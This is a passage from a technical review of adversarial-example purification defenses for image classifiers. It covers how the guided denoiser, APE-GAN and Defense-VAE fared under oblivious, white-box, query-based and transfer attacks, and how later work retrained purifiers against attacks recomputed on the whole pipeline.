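Suppose a picture x has three pixels, whose values may be negative to keep the arithmetic short. The classifier computes the score w·x with w = (1, 6, 1), and the sign of the score is the label. The two clean pictures are (1, 0, 0), with a score of 1, and (−1, 0, 0), with a score of −1.

FGSM with a budget of 0.2 moves each pixel of the first picture against the sign of its weight. The weights are all positive, so the picture becomes (0.8, −0.2, −0.2). Its score is 0.8 − 1.2 − 0.2 = −0.6, and the label is wrong. The second picture becomes (−0.8, 0.2, 0.2), with a score of 0.6.

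Now fit a purifier to pairs like these, for any budget, and to the clean pictures. The attack always shifts all three pixels by the same amount, and the last two should be zero. The purifier can therefore estimate the shift by averaging the last two pixels, and subtract it from all three:

$$D(x) = x - (1, 1, 1)\,\frac{x_2 + x_3}{2}$$

For the attacked picture (0.8, −0.2, −0.2), the average is −0.2, and subtracting it recovers (1, 0, 0) exactly. The purifier restores the second picture in the same way and leaves clean pictures unchanged. Its training error is zero, and of all the linear corrections that fit the pairs, it has the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

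The chain rule gives the weights of the pipeline:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ -\tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 6 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \\ -3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The old attack no longer works because it shifts every pixel equally, which changes the score by a multiple of 1 + 2 − 3 = 0. A test with oblivious FGSM attacks would therefore measure 100% accuracy at any budget.

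But the third weight is now negative, so FGSM on the pipeline moves the third pixel the other way. The change is (−0.2, −0.2, +0.2), which turns the first picture into (0.8, −0.2, 0.2). Its last two pixels average zero, so the purifier subtracts nothing and the whole perturbation reaches the classifier. The score is 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.2 = −0.2, so the label is wrong again.

The purifier helped a little. Without it, a budget of ε can lower the score by up to 8ε, so the attacker needs ε above 1/8, or 0.125. With it, the same budget can lower the score by at most 6ε, so the attacker needs ε above 1/6, or about 0.167.

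Even that gain depends on which purifier the training finds. Every linear purifier that fits the pairs gives the pipeline weights of the form (1, a, −1 − a), and the pairs do not determine a. The purifier above has a = 2. With a = 0, the attacker would need a budget of 0.5, but with a = 10 only about 0.045, much less than with no purifier. This is how Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder could make a classifier easier to fool while APE-GAN made one slightly harder to fool. A guided loss, which compares scores instead of pixels, would not determine a either, because all of these purifiers restore the score perfectly.

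In a real classifier, the direction of an FGSM attack varies from picture to picture, so the training pairs constrain the denoiser in many directions, but they still leave it a lot of freedom. Liao and colleagues had 210,000 attacked pictures, while each input picture for Inception v3 has 268,203 values. Even a linear denoiser that fitted every pair exactly would be unconstrained in at least 58,000 directions, and a U-net is far more flexible.

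### Why the attack needed no workaround

Many defenses of the time failed for another reason, gradient masking. Adversarial images still existed, but standard attacks could not find them because the gradient was missing, random or close to zero. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, and rounding has no useful derivative. With random resizing, the attacker computes a gradient for one random size, but the defense then classifies the image at another. Attackers had to work around these obstacles before they could measure how weak a defense was.

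Athalye and Carlini describe the guided denoiser as a "differentiable, non-randomized neural network". It returns the same output each time for a given input, and backpropagation works through it normally, so an attacker doesn't have to work around randomness or non-differentiable steps.

A purifier's gradients may not be useful to an attacker even if the purifier is differentiable. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a denoiser with a direct connection from input to output in front of a fixed classifier. They trained the denoiser very gently on PGD attacks against the pair, for at most one pass through the data. PGD with 50 steps and five restarts then lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points, even though no component should have blocked the gradient. But an attack that ran the real pipeline forward and approximated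 the gradient on the backward pass succeeded almost every time.

The 2018 attacks are evidence that the guided denoiser did not behave the same way, since ordinary PGD was enough to defeat it.

The guided denoiser cleans a picture in a single pass, which made the full gradient easier for an attacker to compute in 2018 than it is for some other purifiers. CLIPure, for example, cleans each picture by running an optimization on it, so the attacker has to differentiate through every step. According to *TARO* (2026), incomplete gradients had made CLIPure look strong, and attacking with the full gradient cut the accuracy of its two versions from 91.1% and 88.0% to 0.0%. Du and Hill (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, likewise found weaknesses that approximate gradients had missed in purifiers that work in many random steps. They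 saved memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them all.

### DeepMind's test at 2/255

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, tested the guided denoiser along with several other defenses. The researchers, all at DeepMind, wanted to know how far a published accuracy could be from the truth. They defined a defense's obscurity to an attack as the error the attack fails to reveal:

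$$\text{Obscurity}(h, a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' \in N_\epsilon(x)} \ell(h(x'), y)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(a(x)), y)\big]$$

Here h is the complete defense, a is the attack, N_ε(x) is the set of images within the budget, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one. The first term is the error under the worst possible perturbations, and the second is the error under the attack actually run. Nobody can compute the first term exactly for a large network, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound on it.

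For some defenses they needed an attack that works without gradients. They adapted simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), an optimization method that James Spall published in 1992. It nudges all the pixels at once in a random pattern v, whose entries are +1 or −1, then nudges them the opposite way, and compares the two losses L. The average over n patterns approximates the gradient:

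$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{L(x + \delta v_i) - L(x - \delta v_i)}{2\delta}\, v_i$$

In the three-pixel example, L is the pipeline's score. The pattern (1, 1, −1) gives the estimate (6, 6, −6), which is far from the true weights, but the average over all eight possible patterns is exactly (1, 2, −3). An attacker who could see only the scores would therefore find the same attack as one who had the formula for D.

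Gradient-free attacks need a large number of trials. Uesato and colleagues used batches of 8,192 for up to 100 steps on each picture. They describe gradient-free methods as orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient-based ones.

| Defense | Data and budget | Accuracy, weaker attack | Accuracy, stronger attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
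| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | about 1% | Gradients averaged over random resizings |
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% | PGD through the pipeline |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | about 10% | SPSA |

PixelDefend, the last defense in the table, adjusts a picture to make it more probable according to a model of ordinary images. Its long chain of calculations makes the gradient vanish, which is why the attack on it used SPSA.

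Uesato and colleagues reduced the guided denoiser's accuracy to 0% with PGD. They note that the denoiser is differentiable, so "we can simply view the end-to-end model" as one network. They started from a random point within the budget and took at most 100 steps, and many of their attacks finished in fewer than ten. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* lists the denoiser as vulnerable to SPSA, but the 0% result came from PGD. The difference matters because needing SPSA would suggest that the denoiser had at least made attacks take more computation.

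The weaker attack in the guided denoiser's row was oblivious, meaning that it targeted the classifier alone. Accuracy hardly fell under it, so the denoiser's obscurity to this attack was 75 percentage points, the largest gap in the table. Uesato and colleagues argued that such a gap was unsurprising, because even a perfect attack on the classifier need not fool the full pipeline of denoiser and classifier. They also pointed out that Gu and Rigazio had seen the same weakness in 2014.

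They included one defense that they did not expect to fail, a classifier adversarially trained on PGD attacks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it kept 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA, so a stronger or different attack does not bring every defense to zero. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of the images.

An accuracy of 0% at one budget shows that the denoiser gives no useful protection at that budget against an attacker who has the weights. It does not show whether the denoiser made the classifier harder or easier to fool, since an undefended classifier can also fall to 0% there. In Uesato and colleagues' trials, SPSA reduced an undefended ResNet-50 to 0% at 2/255.

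### Choosing the wrong label at 4/255

Athalye and Carlini examined the two defenses from the 2018 CVPR computer vision conference whose papers they read as claiming robustness to white-box attacks. One was the guided denoiser, which they tested using the code and trained weights that Liao and colleagues had released.

Athalye and Carlini ran PGD "end-to-end with no modification", with a budget of 4/255, and accuracy fell to 0%. The logits-guided denoiser had scored 75.2% at the same budget in Liao and colleagues' tests, where the attacks did not take the denoiser into account.

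They also ran a targeted version, which lowers the pipeline's loss for a chosen wrong label. Targeted attacks are usually harder, but this one succeeded on 100% of pictures, using a quarter of the largest perturbation in the denoiser's training.

The other defense, Pixel Deflection, replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the result. The replacement step is random and has no useful derivative, so Athalye and Carlini had to approximate its gradient. Their attack also reduced accuracy to 0%. Targeted attacks succeeded 97% of the time, where success meant that the classifier returned the chosen label at least nine times in ten. By these figures, the trained denoiser was no harder to attack than Pixel Deflection, and the attack on it was simpler.

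### The dispute over realistic attackers

In the body of their paper, Liao and colleagues did not claim that the guided denoiser would survive such an attack. They wrote that white-box attacks "are less likely to happen in practical systems", so defenses against black-box attacks were more desirable, and they conceded in a footnote that their own tests were oblivious. But in their abstract, they say without qualification that the defense makes a classifier more robust to "either white-box or black-box adversarial attacks".

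Athalye and Carlini replied that resistance to oblivious attacks, in which the attacker is unaware of the defense, "is not useful". Carlini and Wagner had introduced this category to study an extremely weak attacker, because some defenses failed even against that. Many published defenses already resisted oblivious attacks. Athalye and Carlini argued that a serious attacker would consider the possibility of a defense and try to get around it. They added that even a black-box attacker may know which defense the owner uses and lack only its exact weights.

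Neither Liao and colleagues nor Athalye and Carlini tested an attack on a trained copy of the guided denoiser. Carlini and Wagner considered such an attack informative only when a defense withstands oblivious attacks but fails under white-box ones, as the guided denoiser does. Liao and colleagues' transfer attacks used undefended or adversarially trained classifiers. Athalye and Carlini relied on their experience that defenses which fail white-box attacks tend to fail black-box attacks too.

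The view that white-box attacks are rare in practice has some support. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues' observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detection system. However, such systems do not give outsiders their weights or answer their queries. An online image classifier may answer queries from outsiders, and anyone could download the guided denoiser's weights.

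An attacker who can query a defended classifier does not need its weights. In *NATTACK*, Li, Li and colleagues (2019) attacked 13 defenses using only the class probabilities each returned. For each image, their method keeps a probability distribution over perturbations. At every step it draws 300 samples, tests them on the defended classifier, and moves the center of the distribution toward those that most reduced the correct label's lead.

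With perturbations limited to 0.031 (about 8/255), this attack fooled the guided denoiser on 95.5% of the ImageNet pictures it had originally labeled correctly, and a white-box attack fooled it on 100%. Both attacks fooled undefended Inception v3 on 100%, so little of the denoiser's protection remained once the attacker could query it.

The attack's basic settings allow up to 600 steps of 300 samples, or 180,000 queries per picture, although many pictures took far fewer. An ImageNet picture took 48 to 71 seconds, compared with four seconds for the white-box method. A model's owner could make the attack impractical by limiting queries, but the limit would provide that protection, not the denoiser.

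Li and colleagues also found that, on CIFAR-10, most of the images that fooled one defended classifier failed against the others. They concluded that this makes white-box attacks somewhat less important in practice, since an attacker cannot count on breaking an unknown system by attacking a substitute. This finding favors Liao and colleagues' position, but the comparison did not include the guided denoiser, and the substitutes were other defenses, not copies of the same one.

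Researchers adopted the critics' standard. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye, Carlini and David Wagner, called for testing every proposed defense with an adaptive attack, one designed after the defense is final and using everything the threat model lets the attacker know. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues described adaptive attacks as the "de facto standard", yet they broke 13 recent defenses whose designers had tried to run such attacks. Attacking the whole pipeline had become normal, but doing it well still required tailoring the attack to each defense.

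### How much progress against transfer attacks

Uesato and colleagues named the guided denoiser and ensemble adversarial training as examples of real progress against black-box attacks, but called much of the reported progress against white-box attacks "illusory". They credited much of the black-box progress to the competition's standardized tests, and hoped that rigorous tests with stronger attackers would lead to similar progress in white-box robustness.

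That credit soon needed qualifying, because *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a better transfer attack. Three of the four researchers had helped create the guided denoiser. They had noticed that defended classifiers rely on different parts of a picture than ordinary ones do, so a perturbation fitted closely to an ordinary classifier's gradient transfers badly. Their attack looks for a perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the picture at once. Computing a gradient for every copy would be slow, but they showed that blurring the gradient of the unshifted picture has almost the same effect.

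They computed attacks on four undefended classifiers together, with a budget of 16/255, and tried the results on the winning competition entry.

| Transfer attack | Share of pictures that fooled the guided denoiser | Range for seven other defenses |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4.9% | 13.4% to 38.1% |
| TSAIL's momentum attack | 38.6% | 32.8% to 67.7% |
| Momentum with random resizing | 57.7% | 45.9% to 82.5% |
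| Momentum with random resizing and blurred gradients | 82.6% | 78.0% to 84.8% |

The guided denoiser was by far the best of the eight defenses against FGSM, but it was about average against the strongest attack, mislabeling more than four in five images. That attack was not designed around the denoiser and used neither its weights nor any queries, so the denoiser failed under the threat model that Liao and colleagues had considered realistic. Dong and colleagues concluded that the defenses they tested were "far from real security" and unfit for real-world use.

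Eight years after the guided denoiser won the competition, *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) still uses it as a benchmark, including it among nine defended settings for comparing transfer attacks.

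## Defense-VAE and attacks left out of training

The attacks that defeated the guided denoiser in 2018 used its weights or sent it thousands of queries. A purifier can also fail against an attacker who knows nothing about it, because the attack differs from those in the purifier's training set. *Defense-VAE* (Li and Ji, December 2018) tested this by leaving one attack at a time out of training. For the first of its four classifiers, leaving out the C&W attack cut accuracy under that attack from 87% to 43%.

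Li and Ji cite neither APE-GAN nor the guided denoiser. They cite Gu and Rigazio only for adding a penalty to a classifier's training loss, and don't mention that the stacked network had been easy to fool.

### An autoencoder with a random code

Defense-VAE is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a design from 2013. Its encoder turns an image into a probability distribution over short codes, the program draws one code z from that distribution, and the decoder turns z into an image. For 28-by-28-pixel images, the code has 128 numbers, the same size as the middle layer of Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder.

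An ordinary VAE learns to reproduce its input, which for an attacked picture could mean reproducing the attack. Li and Ji therefore gave the encoder the attacked picture x* and trained the decoder to produce the clean picture x:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|x^{*})}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x^{*}) \,\Vert\, p(z)\big)$$

Here q(z|x*) is the encoder's distribution over codes, and p(x|z) is the probability the decoder assigns to the clean picture. The first term is the reconstruction error. If the decoder's distribution is a Gaussian of fixed width centered on its output, this term is the squared pixel error, up to constants.

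The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a fixed one, p(z), in which every number in the code has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A number with mean μ and standard deviation σ adds

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\big)$$

to the loss. That is 0 when the number matches the fixed distribution and 2 when its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1. The term pulls the codes of different pictures together, so that most codes decode to something plausible. It also makes detail costly to store, including the detail of an attack.

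Li and Ji made 12 attacked versions of each clean picture. Four came from FGSM, with budgets of 0.25, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4. Another four came from a randomized FGSM with the same budgets, which shifts each pixel slightly up or down at random before taking the gradient step. The last four came from the C&W attack with different learning rates, which set how far its optimizer moves at each step. Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, has 60,000 training pictures, so it gave 720,000 pairs of attacked and clean pictures. Five passes over the pairs were usually enough for training.

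The basic version leaves the classifier unchanged. A second version retrains the classifier on the autoencoder's output. A third fine-tunes both networks together, adding the classifier's loss to L, so the autoencoder's training uses the label, much as the class-label-guided denoiser's does. But Defense-VAE describes no step that recomputes the attacks on the combined network, so even this version learned from attacks on the original classifier.

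### Accuracy and speed

*Defense-VAE* compares its method mainly with Defense-GAN (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018), which trains a GAN on clean images only. For each input, Defense-GAN searches for the latent code that generates the image closest to the input, then passes that image to the classifier.

The table gives average accuracies over three or four classifiers per dataset, under FGSM and randomized FGSM, both at 0.3, and under the C&W attack. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs, which the classifiers sorted into men and women.

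| Dataset | Clean pictures, no defense | Attacked, no defense | Basic Defense-VAE | With retrained classifier | With both networks fine-tuned | Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.1% | 7.6% | 94.9% | 96.1% | 97.6% | 97.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 84.1% | 10.3% | 79.2% | 84.5% | 86.3% | 82.6% |
| CelebA | 95.2% | 5.3% | 91.6% | 93.8% | 94.4% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.6% | 5.4% | 44.3% | 48.8% | 50.4% | 41.0% |

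On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the basic Defense-VAE did worse than Defense-GAN, even though Defense-GAN had not trained on any attacks. Defense-VAE overtook it only after changes to the classifier. On Fashion-MNIST, the fine-tuned version scored higher on attacked pictures than the original classifiers had on clean ones, so some of that gain must have come from improving the classifiers themselves rather than from removing attacks.

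CIFAR-10 was much harder. The FGSM budget of 0.3 was three times the one used in APE-GAN's training, and large enough to damage a color photograph visibly. But the basic version did no better than under FGSM when it faced the C&W attack, which looks for small changes; it averaged 44.3%. Much of the loss probably came from the autoencoder's own blur. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features*, warn that decoders trained on squared error tend to blur textures, which can lead to wrong labels. Li and Ji don't report accuracy on clean images passed through the autoencoder, which would have separated the effect of the blur from that of the attack.

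Defense-VAE's clearer advantage over Defense-GAN was speed. Cleaning 1,000 Fashion-MNIST pictures took 9 seconds with Defense-VAE and 442 seconds with Defense-GAN. For each picture, Defense-GAN takes 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starting codes, or 2,000 steps in total, while Defense-VAE runs its encoder and decoder once.

### Whether the "white-box" attacks included the autoencoder

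Samangouei and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows the classifier and the details of any defense, and who can compute gradients on both. Li and Ji followed their setup and also called their main attacks "white-box". But they describe attacking the classifier and then passing the finished images through the autoencoder. They don't mention computing gradients through the autoencoder, so these attacks were oblivious by the usual definition.

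The accuracies fit this reading. When the C&W attack is aimed at a whole pipeline, it should succeed on nearly every picture. With the basic version in place, it failed on 73% of Fashion-MNIST pictures. Even the undefended classifiers still labeled 8% to 19% of the attacked pictures correctly, so Li and Ji weren't running the attack at full strength.

At least two other groups have tested Defense-VAE. Morlock and Wang (2020), in *MAD-VAE*, reimplemented it for MNIST and matched its published accuracy on attacks against the classifier. They also tried the "Overpowered Attack" of Ajil Jalal and others, which searches for two codes that decode to similar pictures but receive different labels. Accuracy fell to 44.4%, or to 33.5% if a digit had to be labeled correctly at every attack setting to count. An ordinary VAE scored 30.8% and 19.9%.

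Morlock and Wang doubted that these figures measure robustness, because some of the altered digits looked to a person like a different digit. In their example, the change had an L2 distance of 3.8. Carlini and Wagner needed an average of only 2.17 to fool APE-GAN and its classifier on the same dataset, so the attack allowed large changes to the images.

He and Singhal (2021) ran a more direct test in *Adversarial Defense Through High Frequency Loss Variational Autoencoder Decoder and Bayesian Update*. They list Defense-VAE among defenses that assume an attack on the classifier alone. They joined the autoencoder to a classifier retrained on its output and computed four attacks through both, including FGSM, PGD and C&W, on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Accuracy fell, though they give the results only as a chart. Accuracy also fell for Defense-GAN and for their own defense, which is another VAE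 followed by a vote among randomly chosen classifiers.

A stronger attack might well have lowered accuracy further. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), accuracy with a different VAE purifier was 93.6% on clean photographs of faces but 0.0% under an attack with a budget of 16/255 that approximated the purifier's gradient.

### Leaving out one attack

Li and Ji expected new attacks to appear after a purifier was deployed. To simulate this, they trained Defense-VAE on two of their three attacks and tested it on the third, using Fashion-MNIST.

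Leaving out FGSM or its randomized version lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points for every classifier. That isn't much of a test, because the two attacks are nearly the same. Whichever one was missing, the other still showed the autoencoder pictures with almost every pixel shifted along the sign of the gradient. Leaving out the C&W attack was different:

| Classifier | All three attacks in training | C&W left out | C&W left out, DeepFool added |
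|---|---|---|---|
| A | 87.0% | 43.5% | 85.1% |
| B | 73.7% | 34.5% | 71.6% |
| C | 87.5% | 44.5% | 85.2% |
| D | 86.2% | 30.8% | 84.7% |

DeepFool treats the classifier as linear near the image, takes a short step toward the boundary with another class, and repeats this until the label changes. Like the C&W attack, it is designed to keep the L2 distance from the original image small. With DeepFool in the training set, accuracy came within about two points of the original figures.

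The left column matches the results for the retrained classifier, not the basic version. If Li and Ji also retrained the classifier for this test, its training left out cleaned C&W images too, which may explain part of the drop.

They took the recovery as evidence that Defense-VAE can cope with an attack left out of its training. It does show that a purifier need not train on the exact attack it will face. But they chose DeepFool because they already knew it resembled the C&W attack, and a defender can't choose an unknown attack for its resemblance to a known one.

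### APE-GAN outside its training set

Shen and colleagues trained APE-GAN on FGSM alone, with one budget per dataset, and then tried other budgets. The table shows the classifier's error rate after cleaning.

| Dataset | Training budget | Error at each test budget |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.8% at 0.1, 1.1% at 0.2, 2.8% at 0.3, 21.0% at 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 26.4% at 0.1, 45.2% at 0.2, 55.9% at 0.3, 63.4% at 0.4 |
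| ImageNet | 8/255 | 38.0% at 4/255, 40.1% at 8/255, 41.2% at 12/255, 42.4% at 16/255 |

On MNIST, APE-GAN handled smaller perturbation budgets well, but the error rose more than sevenfold when the budget increased from 0.3 to 0.4. Without APE-GAN, the error was already 96.3% at 0.3 and rose only to 98.0% at 0.4.

A possible explanation is that MNIST pixels are nearly all black (0) or white (1). An attack with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel to at most 0.3 and lower a white one to no less than 0.7. A generator that separates black from white at any threshold between those values cleans its training images equally well. With a budget of 0.4, black pixels can reach 0.4 and white ones can fall to 0.6, so a generator with a threshold of 0.35 would turn many black pixels white. A threshold of 0.5 would work for both budgets, but training at 0.3 doesn't favor it over 0.35.

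On ImageNet, the error rose by only 2.3 points when the budget doubled. The undefended classifier's error also varied little, staying between 72% and 75% at all four budgets.

Classifiers trained directly on attacked images can fail in the same way. In the same experiments, an adversarially trained MNIST classifier mislabeled 6.6% of images at 0.3 and 59.8% at 0.4. Kurakin and colleagues describe this as a general drawback of adversarial training, which tends to overfit to both the attack used in training and the limits placed on it.

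The kind of change also mattered. On MNIST, cleaning reduced the error to 2.2% under DeepFool, and to 1.5% and 1.2% under the versions of the C&W attack that limit the L2 and L∞ distances. The error remained much higher under two attacks that change only a few pixels, but by a lot. It was 27.0% under the L0 version of C&W and 38.6% under the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). JSMA estimates how strongly each pixel affects the result and changes the most influential ones until the classifier returns the label the attacker chose. FGSM shifts pixels all over the picture by a moderate amount, so training on it didn't teach the generator that a few bright dots on a black background might be an attack rather than ink.

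On ImageNet, however, the few-pixel L0 version of the C&W attack was easier to remove than FGSM, the attack used in training. It left an error of 29.4%, compared with 40.1% for FGSM.

APE-GAN could undo the C&W attack without having trained on it, but Defense-VAE could not. The difference may come from the datasets, since nobody has run the two on the same data. APE-GAN's best results were on MNIST, where pushing each pixel to black or white removes most small perturbations, whatever their source. That doesn't work on Fashion-MNIST, because its images have many intermediate grays.

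### Why fitting known attacks is not enough

These purifiers were all trained to minimize average loss over a fixed set of attacked pictures, while an attacker with access to the pipeline looks for the worst case within the perturbation budget. Suppose a purifier fails on one in a million of the perturbations within the budget, and the 720,000 training pairs were a random sample of those perturbations, which would cover them better than the three attacks actually used. The sample would contain less than one failure on average, so training would have little or nothing to correct. The attacker needs only one failure per picture and can use the gradient to search for it.

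A squared-error loss also determines what D learns for inputs that do occur in training. Let m(u) be the average of all the clean pictures that could have led to the attacked picture u, each weighted by how often it does so in the training set. The expected error at u splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert D(u) - x \rVert^2 \,\big|\, x^{*} = u\big] = \lVert D(u) - m(u) \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x - m(u) \rVert^2 \,\big|\, x^{*} = u\big]$$

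D cannot change the second part, so its best output is m(u). This average depends on the mix of attacks in training, and a different mix would give a different best output for the same picture u.

A one-pixel example shows the effect. Dark pictures have the value 0.2 and bright ones 0.6, and the classifier labels anything below 0.4 dark. Every training attack shifts the pixel by 0.3 toward the other class, so dark pictures become 0.5 and bright ones 0.3. The best purifier maps 0.5 to 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.6, with no training error. If someone then brightens a dark picture by only 0.1, to 0.3, the classifier alone would label it correctly. But the purifier changes 0.3 to 0.6, so the classifier labels the picture bright.

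Adding the weaker attack to the training set doesn't fully solve the problem. If it makes up a quarter of the pairs, three out of four inputs of 0.3 come from bright pictures, and the best output is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5. The classifier labels that as bright, so the purifier still fails on the weaker attack. With the proportions reversed, it fails on the stronger one. In a real picture, the other pixels usually reveal which attack is present, so the conflict is milder.

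Zhou and colleagues first trained their own purifier on two versions of PGD. When they replaced one of these with an attack that moves pixels, the error under a targeted form of the new attack fell from 13.7% to 7.9% on MNIST. But the error under ordinary PGD, which was still in the training set, rose from 1.9% to 3.7%.

The training objective does not constrain a purifier's output on inputs that never occur in training, which is why a whole family of linear purifiers could fit the same three-pixel pictures.

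Defense-VAE compresses 784 pixels into 128 numbers and is trained to remove particular attacks, but its accuracy still halved when the C&W attack was left out of training. Mahfuz, Sahay and El Gamal (2021), in *Mitigating Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks via Denoising and Compression*, argue that compression leaves no room for unfamiliar perturbations, and contrast it with denoising tailored to a particular attack. Even with a narrow code, if the encoder encodes the input incorrectly, the decoder can return a clean picture of the wrong garment.

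### What carries over to new attacks

Purifiers work fairly well when the attack stays the same and only the network used to compute it changes. The guided denoiser kept most of its accuracy on attacks made with Inception v4, which was not used in its training. Li and Ji tested Defense-VAE on FGSM images computed on substitute networks, which they had trained to imitate the classifier. The basic version's accuracy on MNIST was 97.6%, about the same as for FGSM computed on the classifier itself. But accuracy fell from 82.2% to 76.8% on Fashion-MNIST, and from 45.8% to 34.9% for the two CIFAR-10 classifiers they tested. The substitute attacks on Fashion-MNIST were weaker against undefended classifiers, leaving them with 26.5% accuracy instead of about 11%. They did more harm to the defended classifiers, probably because their perturbations were less like those the autoencoder was trained on.

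Results vary much more on new types of attack. Zhou and colleagues made the most useful comparison, because they retrained APE-GAN and the guided denoiser on the same attacks, targeted and untargeted PGD. The table gives error rates on MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 for PGD and AutoAttack unless stated otherwise. AutoAttack is a fixed set of strong attacks that needs no tuning, and the spatial attack moves pixels instead of changing their values. None of these attacks took the purifier into account.

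| Attack | APE-GAN | Guided denoiser | Zhou and colleagues' purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, untargeted (in training) | 8.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| C&W | 2.3% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| AutoAttack | 12.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Spatial, targeted | 21.4% | 36.4% | 13.7% |
| JSMA | 36.5% | 50.6% | 16.8% |
| PGD at 0.4 | 34.9% | 75.8% | 15.3% |

The guided denoiser removed PGD and its close relatives better than APE-GAN did, but it did much worse than APE-GAN on unfamiliar attacks and at the larger budget. A low error on known attacks is therefore weak evidence of a low error on unfamiliar ones. The ranking of the two designs is not fixed, since the guided denoiser did better than APE-GAN on all six of these attacks on CIFAR-10.

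To make their own purifier less dependent on its training attacks, Zhou and colleagues added a second network that predicts from the encoder's output which attack produced the image. They trained the encoder to make these predictions less accurate. This roughly halved the error on several attacks not used in training, but the error under JSMA was still nine times that under PGD.

Samangouei and colleagues expected Defense-GAN to work against any attack because it trains only on clean images, and *Threat Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defense using Diffusion Models* (2022) argues the same for a diffusion purifier. The Fashion-MNIST results only partly support this claim. With classifier A, Defense-GAN reached 89.6% under the C&W attack, about twice what Defense-VAE reached when C&W was left out of its training. But against FGSM computed on substitute networks, Defense-GAN averaged 49.1%, compared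 with 76.8% for basic Defense-VAE.

Training these purifiers on adversarial images from other source networks, or on more kinds of attack, did not protect them against attacks on the purifier and classifier together. In Zhou and colleagues' MNIST tests, targeted PGD with a budget of 0.3 against the classifier alone left error rates of 3.2% with APE-GAN, 1.3% with the guided denoiser and 1.3% with their own purifier. When they computed the same kind of attack through each purifier, with the same budget, the error rates rose to 99.8%, 62.5% and 58.5%. At a budget of 0.5, all three were at or very near 100%.

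These perturbations were specific to the purifier they targeted. Zhou and colleagues computed attacks through APE-GAN and the guided denoiser that defeated those purifiers. When they gave the same images to their own purifier, the error was only 1.5% and 2.6%, respectively, though it could not remove perturbations computed through itself.

*Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) suggests that this weakness may occur because the attacks used in training stay the same while the purifier changes.

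## Training against the whole pipeline, and denoisers with guarantees

Until 2019, most designers of purifiers trained them on attacks computed once, against the classifier alone. To fix this, some researchers recomputed the attacks throughout training, against the current purifier. Their purifiers resisted white-box attacks far better than earlier ones, though not as well as an adversarially trained classifier. Others stopped training on attacks and taught denoisers to remove random noise that the defender adds on purpose. This gives a mathematical guarantee, but only against small changes to the image.

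### Recomputing the attack at every step

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, took the objective that Mądry and colleagues had used for classifiers and applied it to a purifier:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} J\big(D_\phi(x+\delta),\, y\big) + \lambda\, d\big(D_\phi(x),\, x\big)\Big]$$

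Here φ is the purifier's weights, δ is the perturbation and J is the classifier's loss on the purified image. The inner maximization represents the attacker, who looks for the perturbation within the budget that raises J the most. The outer minimization represents the defender, who adjusts φ to keep J low even under that perturbation. The last term penalizes the purifier for altering clean images. The target classifier's weights stay fixed.

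Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so the training program approximates it with PGD. For each batch of clean pictures, it runs PGD through both networks to find a perturbation for each picture, then adjusts the purifier once to lower the loss. This changes the purifier slightly, so the program runs new attacks for the next batch. If an adjustment fixes one weakness but creates another, later attacks will tend to find the new one, which a fixed set of attacked pictures can't do.

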